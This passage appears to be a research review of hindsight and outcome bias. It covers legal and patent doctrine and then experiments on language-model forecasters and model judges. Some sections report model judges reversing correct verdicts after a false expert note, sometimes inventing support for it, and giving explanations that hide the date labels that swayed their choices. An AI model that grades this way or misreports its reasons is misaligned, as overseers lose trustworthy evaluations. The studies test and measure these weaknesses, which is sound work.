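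In an ordinary split trial, the jury still knows that an accident happened. Wexler and Schopp proposed in 1989 that the jurors who judge negligence shouldn't be told about the accident at all. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only complete solution, but they call it unprecedented and very hard to arrange. Jurors would guess that something had gone wrong, just as doctors do when a lawyer sends them a file. Splitting a trial also takes extra time, and it can keep useful evidence from jurors when the severity of an injury bears on what the defendant did.

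After an accident, the owner often repairs whatever caused it. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using such a repair to prove negligence. If Duluth hired an operator in the spring after the flood, jurors might take that as an admission that it should have hired one earlier. They could be wrong, because a city that reasonably put the risk at 9% before the flood and 13% after it would have been right to hire an operator only after the flood.

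The usual justification for the rule is that owners would hesitate to make things safer if the repair could make them lose the lawsuit. But the rule also excludes some good evidence. When an owner fixes a known hazard in ten minutes with a two-dollar bolt, the repair shows how small the burden of prevention was. A plaintiff can still use evidence of a repair for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible when the defendant denies it.

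*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, objects more generally to excluding outcomes, because a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. A patient's death, for example, can be such evidence when the judge knows little about the physician. The article finds that courts have never systematically worked out when outcomes are good evidence, and that they admit them in some areas of law but not in others. A strict ban would protect careful defendants who were unlucky, but also some careless ones whose carelessness shows mainly in the harm it caused.

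### Judging an invention after reading about it

Hindsight is also a problem in patent law. An invention doesn't deserve a patent if it would have been obvious, before the inventor applied, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners always know the solution when they judge this, because they have to read the application first. Mandel compares their position to an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes for a listener. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to recognize half of the tunes, but the listeners recognized 3%.

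Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested mock jurors on two inventions from real lawsuits. For one, the problem was how to teach baseball pitchers without individual coaching. All the jurors read about the problem and earlier products, and some also read a sentence describing the solution, a ball marked with the finger positions for each pitch. Of the jurors who didn't know the solution, 24% thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who did. When Mandel pooled these results with those of a second, identical study, the figures were 34% and 71%. For the other invention, a fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic, knowing the solution raised the share from 23% to more than half.

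Warning the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference. Neither did the Supreme Court's framework from *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case unrelated to the police officer's. Under that framework, the decision-maker sets out the earlier technology, how the invention differs from it and the level of ordinary skill before reaching a conclusion.

*Not So Obvious After All*, a 2012 article in the *Georgia Law Review*, disputes that this is bias. It argues that Mandel asked his two groups different questions, since one judged whether *a* solution would be obvious and the other whether *this* solution was. It also argues that an untrained juror who has read one page about fishing lures may find any technical problem baffling. Seeing the answer would then help the juror understand the field roughly as a skilled person does, and so correct the opposite mistake of judging an obvious solution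 not obvious.

The article reports a survey that tested this by asking students about an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans between the teeth. Among students who were not shown the solution, 48% thought that a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who were shown it. A third group learned that somebody had solved the problem and saw four candidate designs, but was not told which was the real one. In that group, 38% called the real design obvious. A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four designs, and 58% called the real design obvious.

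The article treats 58% as a sign of what skilled people would say, and notes that it doesn't differ significantly from the 70% among those who saw the answer. But 58% is slightly closer to the 48% among those who didn't, and with about 50 people in a group, such differences are hard to tell from chance. Students also don't gain a toothbrush engineer's skill from five minutes with a pen. Answers depended heavily on presentation, which is a serious weakness in this kind of research. In the third group, 90% called the first design on the list obvious, and only 6% said the same of the last.

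Requiring written evidence is a stricter safeguard against hindsight than a warning. For years, the appeals court that hears American patent cases let an examiner reject an invention as an obvious combination of two earlier ones only if something in the earlier work or elsewhere taught, suggested or motivated the combination. The examiner couldn't simply assert that the step looked easy. Critics argued that this let people patent trivial combinations that nobody had bothered to write about. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight but refused to make the test a rigid requirement.

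Holte and Sichelman (2019) found in *Cycles of Obviousness* that courts declared inventions obvious substantially more often after that ruling than before it, which suggests the rule had affected real cases. Yet Mandel had found in *Patently Non-Obvious II* that explaining the suggestion test to mock jurors didn't reduce their hindsight bias. Both results may be right, because a judge who must name a document and defend the choice on appeal has less freedom than a juror who only hears the test read out. The increase doesn't show whether the earlier or later decisions were more accurate, and the ruling may also have changed which patents people litigated.

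The European Patent Office uses the *problem-and-solution approach*, which is meant to make the examiner start where the inventor started. The examiner first picks the closest earlier product or method, then identifies how the invention differs from it and what technical effect the difference has. The examiner uses that effect to define the problem that a skilled person would have faced. Finally, the examiner asks whether the earlier technology would have led that person to the invention. Showing that the person could have arrived at it is not enough, because in hindsight there is nearly always some possible route.

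The wording of the problem must not give away any of the solution. If the closest earlier product to the baseball was a booklet with photographs of grips, "How can a beginner learn the grips more easily without a coach?" is a fair statement of the problem, but "Where should one mark the finger positions on a ball?" is not. In the *John Deere* case, the US Supreme Court made the kind of mistake this step is meant to prevent. William Graham had rearranged the parts of a plow so that its shank could flex along its whole length. The Court reasoned that a skilled person who knew such flexing was useful would immediately see what to do. *Not So Obvious After All* points out that it was Graham who realized the flexing was useful. A fairer problem would have been how to stop plows from breaking when they hit rocks.

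The European method can't fully remove hindsight. The examiner chooses the closest earlier product after reading the application, and so may pick one that leads easily to the solution. The inventor may have started with a different product and tried a dozen others first. Some inventors' main achievement is noticing a problem that others had overlooked, and an examiner who starts with the problem already stated may miss that. Because the method requires a prompt in the earlier technology, it also shares a drawback with the American suggestion test. Some routine improvements will earn patents, and competitors will have to pay to use them or work around them.

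Patent law also uses some later facts to resist hindsight. In 1897, an American appeals court considered an improvement to the sewing machine that by then looked simple. The court upheld the patent because a great many skilled mechanics had worked on such machines for 20 years without thinking of the improvement. Their failure was evidence of how hard the problem had been for people who didn't know the answer. The invention was later used in more than nine million machines, but this was weaker evidence of difficulty, because a useful thing can sell well and still be obvious.

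Mandel proposes splitting the decision inside the patent office, so that somebody assesses the problem and the earlier technology before learning what the inventor did. He considers this, together with a similar change to jury trials, the only known way to eliminate hindsight bias. But someone who has read the application would still have to write the description of the problem, and a careless description could give away the answer. The split would also add work to hundreds of thousands of applications a year. And because an examiner may miss a solution that a specialist would have found, the office would probably grant some patents on steps that every engineer in the field could have taken.

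## Language models told the outcome and asked to set it aside

A person who has learned an inventor's solution can't go back to not knowing it, but a language model in one sense can, because each request can start with no trace of earlier ones. A researcher can therefore have the same model judge the same situation both with and without the outcome. In separate requests, the model also can't remember its first answer and repeat it, as Baron and Hershey's students often did.

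Fischhoff's experiment is easy to repeat with a language model. The same model takes the place of both the Before group and the After group, so differences between groups of people can't explain the gap. A model may still give different answers to the same question, so a researcher needs many situations to average out this variation. The experiments below put the outcome in the prompt. A later section covers the separate problem of outcomes that a model already knows from its training.

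### An early battery of 30 biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a managerial decision that differed almost only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then adapted the wording to 200 settings, such as a telecommunications company launching a new service package. Each setting had five variants, making 1,000 tests per bias. The tested models reasoned freely about each version before choosing an answer on a seven-point or eleven-point scale.

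They scored each pair of answers with a single formula:

$$m=\frac{k\,(|a_1-y_1|-|a_2-y_2|)}{\max(|a_1-y_1|,\,|a_2-y_2|)}.$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are reference values for the test, and *k* is a constant. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two answers were equally far from their reference values. Malberg and colleagues found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the models. This is a weak claim about hindsight bias, because some of the models may have shown none, and the models are now old.

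A score like this also doesn't show whether an answer should have changed. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of a company's customers will renew their contracts, then answers 50% after being told that 40% renewed. Its distance from the true figure has fallen from 20 points to 10, so with *k* = 1 the score is 0.5. The model should have gone all the way to 40% if it was asked what share of customers renewed, but the same change may be hindsight bias if the question was what a manager would have estimated beforehand. Even then, Hedden would argue that the true figure is some evidence of what the manager's information supported.

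A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking both questions. The researcher can also choose which outcome to disclose, as Fischhoff did, so that a shift towards the disclosed outcome isn't reliably a shift towards the truth.

### Ninety everyday situations

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did both in one of five experiments. The material came from ProbCOPA, a public collection of short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. Both consequences may happen, or neither. Jhang set aside 15 of the 105 situations for development and tested the models on the other 90. For each consequence, the model answered four questions in separate calls:

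- In the *forecast* (F), it read the situation and said how likely the consequence was.
- In the *instructed reconstruction* (HI), it learned that the consequence had happened, and had to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone".
- In the *uninstructed reconstruction* (HP), it learned the same thing and answered the same backward-looking question, but without being told to ignore the outcome.
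- In the *check* (PO), it learned that the consequence had happened and then answered the forecast question again. The right answer is 100%.

The model also answered everything in two formats, once with a single number and once with five estimates and a weight for each, which makes 16 calls per situation and 1,440 per model. The paper is mainly about whether asking for five estimates reduces bias. This section is about what happens when a model learns the outcome, which the single-number answers show most simply.

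Jhang measures the shift in the instructed reconstruction as

$$b=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[\mathrm{HI}(O_k)-\mathrm{F}(O_k)\right],$$

where *O*₁ and *O*₂ are the two consequences. In words, *b* is how far the model's reconstructed forecast rises above its real forecast, averaged over the two consequences. A positive *b* is the human pattern. Replacing HI with HP gives the shift without the instruction, *b*<sub>HP</sub>.

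In an invented item of the same form, Priya leaves soup on a high flame and goes to answer the door. The two consequences are that the soup boils over and that the smoke alarm goes off. A model forecasts 70% for the first and 20% for the second. When told that each one happened and instructed to ignore this, it answers 72% and 26%, so *b* = ½[(72 − 70) + (26 − 20)] = 4 points. Without the instruction it answers 90% and 60%, so *b*<sub>HP</sub> = ½[(90 − 70) + (60 − 20)] = 30 points. On the check it answers 100% and 98%, on average one point below the correct 100%.

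### With and without the instruction

Jhang ran five models. Three are recent commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang ran Gemini with both low and high reasoning effort. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, are models that anyone can download. These are the average results in percentage points. Each figure for the shift without the instruction is the sum of two averages Jhang published, the shift with the instruction and the extra shift without it.

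| Model | Shift with the instruction (*b*) | Shift without it (*b*<sub>HP</sub>) | Shortfall on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 24.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 46.4 | 6.0 |

No model showed the human pattern when told to set the outcome aside. Fischhoff's students, given much the same instruction, still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Jhang had registered the prediction that models would also raise theirs, and formally tested it on the three commercial models. The results did not support it for any of them, including Gemini at both settings. The average changes were all slightly negative, although the 95% interval for Gemini at low effort just reached zero.

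Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points, more than four times the 10.8 points in Fischhoff's first experiment. With a shift that large, the models may have misread the question rather than shown hindsight bias in the usual sense. If a model's forecasts averaged 50%, a rise of 46 points would bring its answers to 96%, which is about what it would say if asked whether the event happened. Either way, the estimates are useless for grading decisions on what was foreseeable.

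The instruction therefore helps a lot when the shift is large. It did not help Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini at high effort. Claude's estimates were within a point of its forecasts without the instruction and about three points below them with it.

After simulations on the development items, Jhang kept the formal test of the instruction's effect only for Claude and for Gemini at high effort, where the effects were smallest. The test confirmed effects of 3.9 and 0.9 points, both below the five points Jhang had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The figures for the other models, including the largest effects, are descriptive. Still, the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 44 to 52 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its effect.

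### Ignoring the outcome when it matters

The check makes the two most resistant results seem less impressive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort had just been told that a consequence had happened, yet on average they gave it a probability of only about 75%. They may have interpreted the question as a request for another forecast, or they may give little weight to a stated outcome whatever they are asked. A judge that gives outcomes little weight would avoid hindsight bias but would also miss any legitimate evidence they provide.

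GPT-6.1 Sol distinguished the two tasks better than the other models did, but only when the prompt specified which one to do. It answered 100% on every check, and with the instruction, its reconstructions stayed within about two points of its forecasts on average.

Increasing Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from low to high removed the nine-point rise in the uninstructed reconstruction, but it widened the shortfall on the check from 6 points to 24. The comparison is imperfect because Jhang made some of the high-effort calls later and under a different schedule.

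Individual answers can also move a lot even when the average is near zero. For gpt-oss-120b, *b* averaged 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.8. With 89 situations, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 13 points between situations. (The ninetieth dropped out because the provider's safety filter kept blocking calls that disclosed one of its consequences.) For Qwen3-8B the standard deviation was about 22 points. Some of this spread is ordinary variation between calls, but a user who grades a single case still can't rely on the average.

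### Why the shift might be negative

A negative *b* means that learning of an event made the model rate it slightly less foreseeable than it had when forecasting. One natural explanation is that the model overcorrects, adjusting its answer too far against the direction in which the outcome would push it. Jhang doesn't identify a cause but mentions other possibilities, including the wording of the reconstruction question and the models' earlier exposure to the items.

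Overcorrection would be an error too, and it would favour whoever made the decision. In the Duluth case, the city should have hired an operator if the yearly risk of a flood was above 10%. A judge whose honest estimate was 12%, but who subtracted three percentage points to compensate for knowing about the flood, would arrive at 9% and wrongly clear the city. Jhang's averages combine likely and unlikely consequences, so they don't show whether a model would subtract as much from a risk that small.

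The direction of the shift also depends on how the model gives its answer. When gpt-oss-120b gave five weighted estimates, they shifted upwards by an average of 6.2 points with the instruction, close to the human pattern. Gemini's average shift at high effort went from −4.0 points to 0.5, and Claude's from −3.2 to −1.4, while GPT-6.1 Sol's hardly changed. The five-estimate format also raised gpt-oss-120b's shortfall on the check from 7.2 points to 17.9. Someone who tests an instruction with one answer format and then uses another may therefore get a different bias from the one they measured.

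### What everyday items leave out

Jhang's paper is a single-author preprint. Its situations have been public for years (the original collection dates from 2011), so the models may have been trained on them, perhaps along with the consequences that the collection marks as more plausible. A model that remembers these answers is a poor Before group, because its forecasts already draw on them. Jhang therefore describes *b* as a shift in reconstructed forecasts and doesn't claim that it separates hindsight bias from memory.

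The situations are also only a sentence or so long, so a model can set the outcome aside by rereading the text and forecasting again. In a long medical file, knowing the outcome may also change which entries seem important, and an instruction that works on one sentence may not undo that.

These situations include no decision to grade, so the experiment is evidence about hindsight bias, not outcome bias. No one seems to have published a replication of the heart operation or Duluth flood studies on current models. In the nearest result, Toubia and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the operation. This result is not enough reason to assume that newer models also rate decisions evenly.

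### Finished cases and unfinished ones

Medical records are a harder test, because the outcome is only one of many things that a reader learns later. *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is about how exposure to future data affects a model's judgment. According to Jhang's summary, when models compared clinical timelines, their judgments shifted in ways consistent with hindsight. Such shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. A blood test on Tuesday may show that a fever on Monday came from an infection. A judge should use that result to decide what the patient had on Monday, but not to decide whether the doctor was careful that day.

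Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much easier a case becomes once somebody has collected all the facts. The study compares two ways of choosing evidence and doesn't test for hindsight bias. Working forwards, a model starts with the patient's complaint and requests one piece of information at a time, without knowing what the answer will be. Working backwards, the same model reads the whole finished case except the diagnosis and ranks the facts that would have been most useful. In both conditions, a new model call then makes a diagnosis from the complaint and the facts chosen so far.

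When the model worked forwards, the diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. With the three facts the model ranked highest in retrospect, the diagnosis was right in 73.5%. The gap was smaller after twelve requests, with 52.5% right working forwards and 77.3% working backwards.

Some of the difference comes from wasted requests, since only 58.7% produced a new fact. The rest repeated something the model already had or asked for something the case didn't contain, so three requests yielded about two facts on average. Ling therefore limited the facts chosen in retrospect to the number the forward search had found, and they still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. So about 10 of the 40 points came from having fewer facts, and about 30 from having less useful ones. Clumsy wording of the requests doesn't explain the gap. On a set of 120 cases, a model that chose from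 a fixed menu of questions did no better after three requests than one that wrote its own.

In 64.6% of cases, the model working forwards failed to uncover within six requests the fact it later ranked as most useful. For a patient with an overlooked clot in the lung, like the one in the Rotterdam study, a model working forwards might ask about fever, then cough, then smoking, and never learn that one calf is swollen. If it were shown the finished case, it would rank the swollen calf as the most useful fact.

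Ling tested whether the missing facts caused the wrong diagnoses by adding them. In a small group of 33 cases, adding the fact ranked highest in retrospect corrected a wrong diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case.

The main figures apply only to cases that the model could already solve when it saw everything. Of 320 cases, it solved 190, and 181 remained after further exclusions. This rules out missing medical knowledge as the main explanation, but the percentages therefore don't describe cases in general. The paper identifies the model as GPT-5.5 in its methods section but as DeepSeek V3.2 in its appendix, which lists GPT-5.5 as the grader of the diagnoses. However, the gap appeared in all four models that Ling compared on a shared set of 59 cases, and the 95% interval excluded zero for three of them.

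This is relevant to any judge who reads a finished case and asks why the doctor didn't check the calf sooner. Ling's figures give some idea of how many wrong turns someone misses by starting at the exit of Fischhoff's maze. A model that faulted the doctor for not finding the decisive fact within six questions would be applying a standard that the model itself failed almost two times out of three in these cases.

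The text of a case may also contain hindsight before any judge reads it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits medical benchmarks for this problem, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database to examine both simulated patients and how people construct the cases. Someone who writes up a case after a blood clot has been diagnosed has reason to keep the swollen calf and leave out a dozen findings that led nowhere. That selection gives a language model a strong clue, even if no sentence mentions the clot. Telling the model to ignore the outcome would then help little, because the text never states one.

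## Model judges shown a result, a reference answer or an earlier score

Jhang's models estimated probabilities but did not grade decisions. A direct test for outcome bias would give a model judge the record of one decision twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, and compare the grades. No published study seems to have done this while keeping everything else the same. The heart operation scenario that Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini comes closest, but the operation's risk changed along with its outcome.

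Other experiments have shown judges other kinds of information that shouldn't settle the grade. These were, from most to least like an outcome, the rest of an agent's run, a false report that the agent had failed, a low score from an earlier judge, a reference answer, and a label giving a text's date or author.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in model judges, also includes "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. This only partly resembles outcome bias, because a wrong answer to a sum means that some step was wrong, but losing a bet at good odds doesn't show whether the decision to bet was right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies the same catalogue to newer judges.

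### The same action with and without what followed

In one experiment in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, researchers took successful runs by an agent in a simulated household that included moments when the right action looks like a detour. For example, an agent standing at a table with a mug has to walk away to the microwave to heat it before putting it down. The researchers asked six models whether the next action had helped to achieve the goal. Each model answered once after seeing the run up to that action and once after seeing the whole run, with any label of success removed. The average score from JEV, a model that returns choices and scores instead of text, rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale when it saw the whole run. The other five models' scores also rose.

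Every run succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether the same action would have scored lower in a run that failed. The rise in score may also be correct, since going to the microwave did help.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. JEV was shown the whole of 462 runs and answered one of two questions about each action. Asked whether the task would succeed after the action, it gave an average of 0.63 to actions that completed part of the task and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. Asked whether the action had helped, it gave averages of 0.66 and 0.30. The question about success has the same answer for every action in a run, so a useless step in a successful run scores almost as well as a decisive one. That makes it a poor question for grading individual decisions when the judge can see the ending.

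### A false report of failure

Some judges have tools to check an agent's work, for example by querying the database it changed or running its code. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether these tools protect a judge from a false report. They used four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b) and five sets of agent runs for which automatic checks had established the true result. Each judge graded each run three times, and the majority decided whether it passed or failed. The judge then graded the run three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

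The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and it reversed at least some for every judge on every set. In one run, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived whether or not it was shown the note, but it marked the run as a failure only when shown the note.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and an expert 95%, their errors are independent, and passes and failures are equally common. When they disagree, the odds are about two to one that the expert is right (0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90). But a judge that has just counted the rows should give its own finding much more weight. If that finding is 99% reliable, the odds are about five to one that the judge is right. Brown and colleagues always made the note contradict the judge's first verdict, so it carried no real information,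 but the judges were given no more sign of this than Fischhoff's readers were given that an ending was invented.

The researchers had another model compare each harmful reversal with the same judge's work without the note. That model attributed 67% of Sonnet's reversals and 75% of Opus's to over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then sided with the expert. In the others, the judge invented support for the note or stopped looking once it found something that agreed with it. The two Claude judges also reversed themselves somewhat more often after longer investigations. Long investigations may be a sign of difficult cases, so this doesn't show that checking makes a judge easier to mislead.

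In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 listed the kinds of error in failed runs. A note asserting that an error was present influenced it far more than a note asking it to check for one. Notes also had more effect when they said "definitely" rather than "might", and when they were attributed to a domain expert rather than an earlier model judge. The effect of assertions matters for outcome knowledge because judges are usually told the outcome as a flat statement of fact, such as "the patient died". On four of the five sets in the pass-or-fail task, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did.

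The experiment still doesn't test outcome bias, because the judges had to decide whether the agent succeeded, and the note misled them about that. If a judge were asked instead whether the agent had chosen sensibly, it could accept a true report of failure and still grade the choice fairly.

Simple prompt changes reduced the harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and also led judges to reject notes that would have corrected a mistake. Making a written record in advance may work better. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) found that agents rarely spoiled correct work in response to mistaken criticism if they had first written down their claims and their confidence in them. Writing the same record after reading the criticism helped very little.

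### A low score from an earlier judge

When an agent submits revised work, the prompt may still contain the previous judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such scores on eight models, all now fairly old. The models graded 20 fixed texts of reasonable quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained no history in one condition, described the text as a revision in another, and in a third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text.

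These are the average changes between the condition with no history and the one with a prior score, over about 185,000 valid answers:

| Judge | Change in score (points) | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
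| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The 95% interval for the change in score was entirely below zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The change was smallest on code reviews, averaging −0.05 points, compared with about −0.3 on summaries, stories and factual answers.

Anchoring normally moves an estimate towards a number, so a prior score of 1 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. GPT-4.1's average grade for one story fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score, but the probability of a grade in the fours barely depended on the size of that score. The model may have been reacting to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. Describing the story as a revision, without giving a score, had already lowered the average to 4.80. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompt with the score also added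 the attempt number.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. Without either remedy, showing the model a prior score lowered its grade by 0.43 points. Telling the model to reason aloud about each criterion before grading increased the drop to 0.63. When they instead warned it to disregard prior scores, the drop was 0.46. The warning did stop higher prior scores from producing higher grades, so a researcher who checked only for that pattern would have thought the warning worked.

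The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. For 219 messages, showing the model a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the false label. Of 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it didn't see the wrong label and 11% when it did. Tests on one summary and one company's messages can't establish when a warning will work, but they show that a warning that works on one task may not work on another.

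A model judge may also see an earlier judgment of its own. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six Polish criminal cases. In half of the trials, the model rated the defendant's guilt after reading one side's evidence and again after reading the other's. In the rest, it gave only a final rating. Giving the first rating influenced GPT-4o's final one, though not in the same way as it influenced people's, and had a weaker effect on GPT-5.2. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation helped only to a limited extent and inconsistently. The effect of the first rating complicates sequential unmasking, in which the judge records a grade before learning the outcome and grades again afterwards. If both grades come from the same conversation, the second may differ partly because the judge has already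 given the first.

### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer often should affect the grade, since a judge that can't solve a problem needs some way to recognize a correct solution. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when such help makes judging worse. They collected 1,056 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one, across 12 kinds of task. A judge was right about a pair if it scored the better answer more than half a point higher. Reference answers raised the accuracy of all six models, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Rubrics changed it by −0.3 to 3.3 points.

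Another model then rewrote the worse answers to exploit the reference or rubric while trying to preserve their meaning. The reference had raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs, but it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the altered ones.

Li and colleagues studied specific weaknesses of model judges on harder tasks. In one test, judges had to find the error in a flawed solution to an olympiad mathematics problem. Some judges that had found the error missed it after the solution was rewritten in the style of the official one, with phrases such as "let x be" and "therefore". Rubrics also led judges to overlook faults that the criteria didn't mention and to give similar marks on criteria that should have been independent.

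The weakness closest to hindsight bias is *solution fixation*, in which the judge penalizes a valid solution for differing from the reference. A patent examiner who has read the application faces a similar danger. Rewriting answers to exploit solution fixation succeeded more than 45% of the time with QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. However, the researchers altered these answers to mislead judges, so the success rates don't show how often a reference misleads a judge on ordinary work. They also didn't ask any judge what someone without the reference could have worked out, which is the question a grader of past decisions needs to answer.

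### Reasons that leave out the influence

Developers could find biased grades by reading judges' explanations if the judges mentioned the information that swayed them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, do so. Each model chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and briefly explained each choice. The researchers gave each text an invented label about its date or author, then swapped the labels and asked again.

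GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and again no explanation mentioned the dates. A date might matter a little for a factual answer, because recent science is usually better, but there seems to be little reason for it to decide which of two stories is better written.

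Two models often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers, Gemma-3-27B in 46% of explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so 5% of the time, and both shifted by about 30 points. The dates therefore affected the models' choices whether or not their explanations mentioned them.

The judges had been asked for only a short explanation, and a longer one might have revealed more. In Brown's experiment, for example, a reader of the investigation record could see a judge reach one conclusion and then adopt the other. But the Rotterdam supervisors also seldom mentioned the outcome in their comments, even though it affected their marks. Comparing grades given with and without the information is a more reliable test than reading the judge's reasons.

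### Catching faults and merely suspecting them

A comparison of that kind needs a suitable control, and Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading a judge's results can be without one. The study used a simulated customer-support desk where a fixed script handled each request correctly. Mohammadi made faulty versions of these runs by changing one step at a time, for example by removing the check that a customer was eligible for a refund. Each faulty run therefore had a *clean parent*, the correct run it came from.

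One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. This share is called *recall*, and taken alone it suggests that the judge found many of the faults.

It found none of them. For these faults, the request and reply were exactly the same as in the clean parent, so the judge had no information that could distinguish the two. It flagged the clean parents just as often. Mohammadi measures this with *paired discrimination*,

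$$\Delta=\text{share of faulty runs flagged}-\text{share of their clean parents flagged},$$

which was zero for all four kinds of fault. The apparent success came from the judge's general tendency to suspect certain sorts of request. A smaller model that read every step showed the same problem in an extreme form. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs and 100% of the clean ones.

When the 14-billion-parameter model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every hidden fault of the four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, catching only 18% of the cases in which the agent had added an invented promise. When it could read every step but was asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69 instead of 1.

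This experiment tests what happens when a judge lacks information about the process, so it isn't a test of hindsight bias. But a test of outcome bias would also need to compare each run with a near-identical one.

### A test with two endings

An outcome-swap test would start with the record of a decision whose odds are known. For example, an agent books a flight with a short connection that 95% of passengers make, according to the airline's figures in the record. Missing it would cost the traveller about 1,000 dollars. The agent's choice is sound because the expected loss is about 50 dollars, while the next-best flight costs 300 dollars more. The researcher cuts the record off immediately after the booking and adds one sentence, saying either that the traveller made the connection or that she missed it because her first flight was late.

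The judge grades each version several times, each time in a separate request. The outcome bias is the average grade with the good ending minus the average grade with the bad one, across all records. If the flight booking gets 8 out of 10 when the traveller makes the connection and 5 when she misses it, the difference for that record is 3 points. Grading a version with no ending would separate the credit given for the good outcome from the blame given for the bad one. If that version gets 7.5, the good ending added half a point and the bad one took off 2.5.

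The researcher should also ask, in separate requests, how likely the traveller had been to make the connection. Suppose the judge's estimate falls from 95% to 70% when it reads that she missed the connection. Hindsight bias may then explain some or all of the lower grade, because a 30% risk of losing 1,000 dollars would make the cheaper flight only about as good as the alternative.

A difference of zero in the outcome-swap test is a good result only if the judge can use the ending when it is evidence about the process. Jhang's check left that in doubt for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test therefore needs a control in which the ending is such evidence. In the control, the record includes the agent's statement that it checked both flights but not the results of the check. In the bad ending, the traveller finds that the airline had cancelled the second flight a week before the agent booked it.

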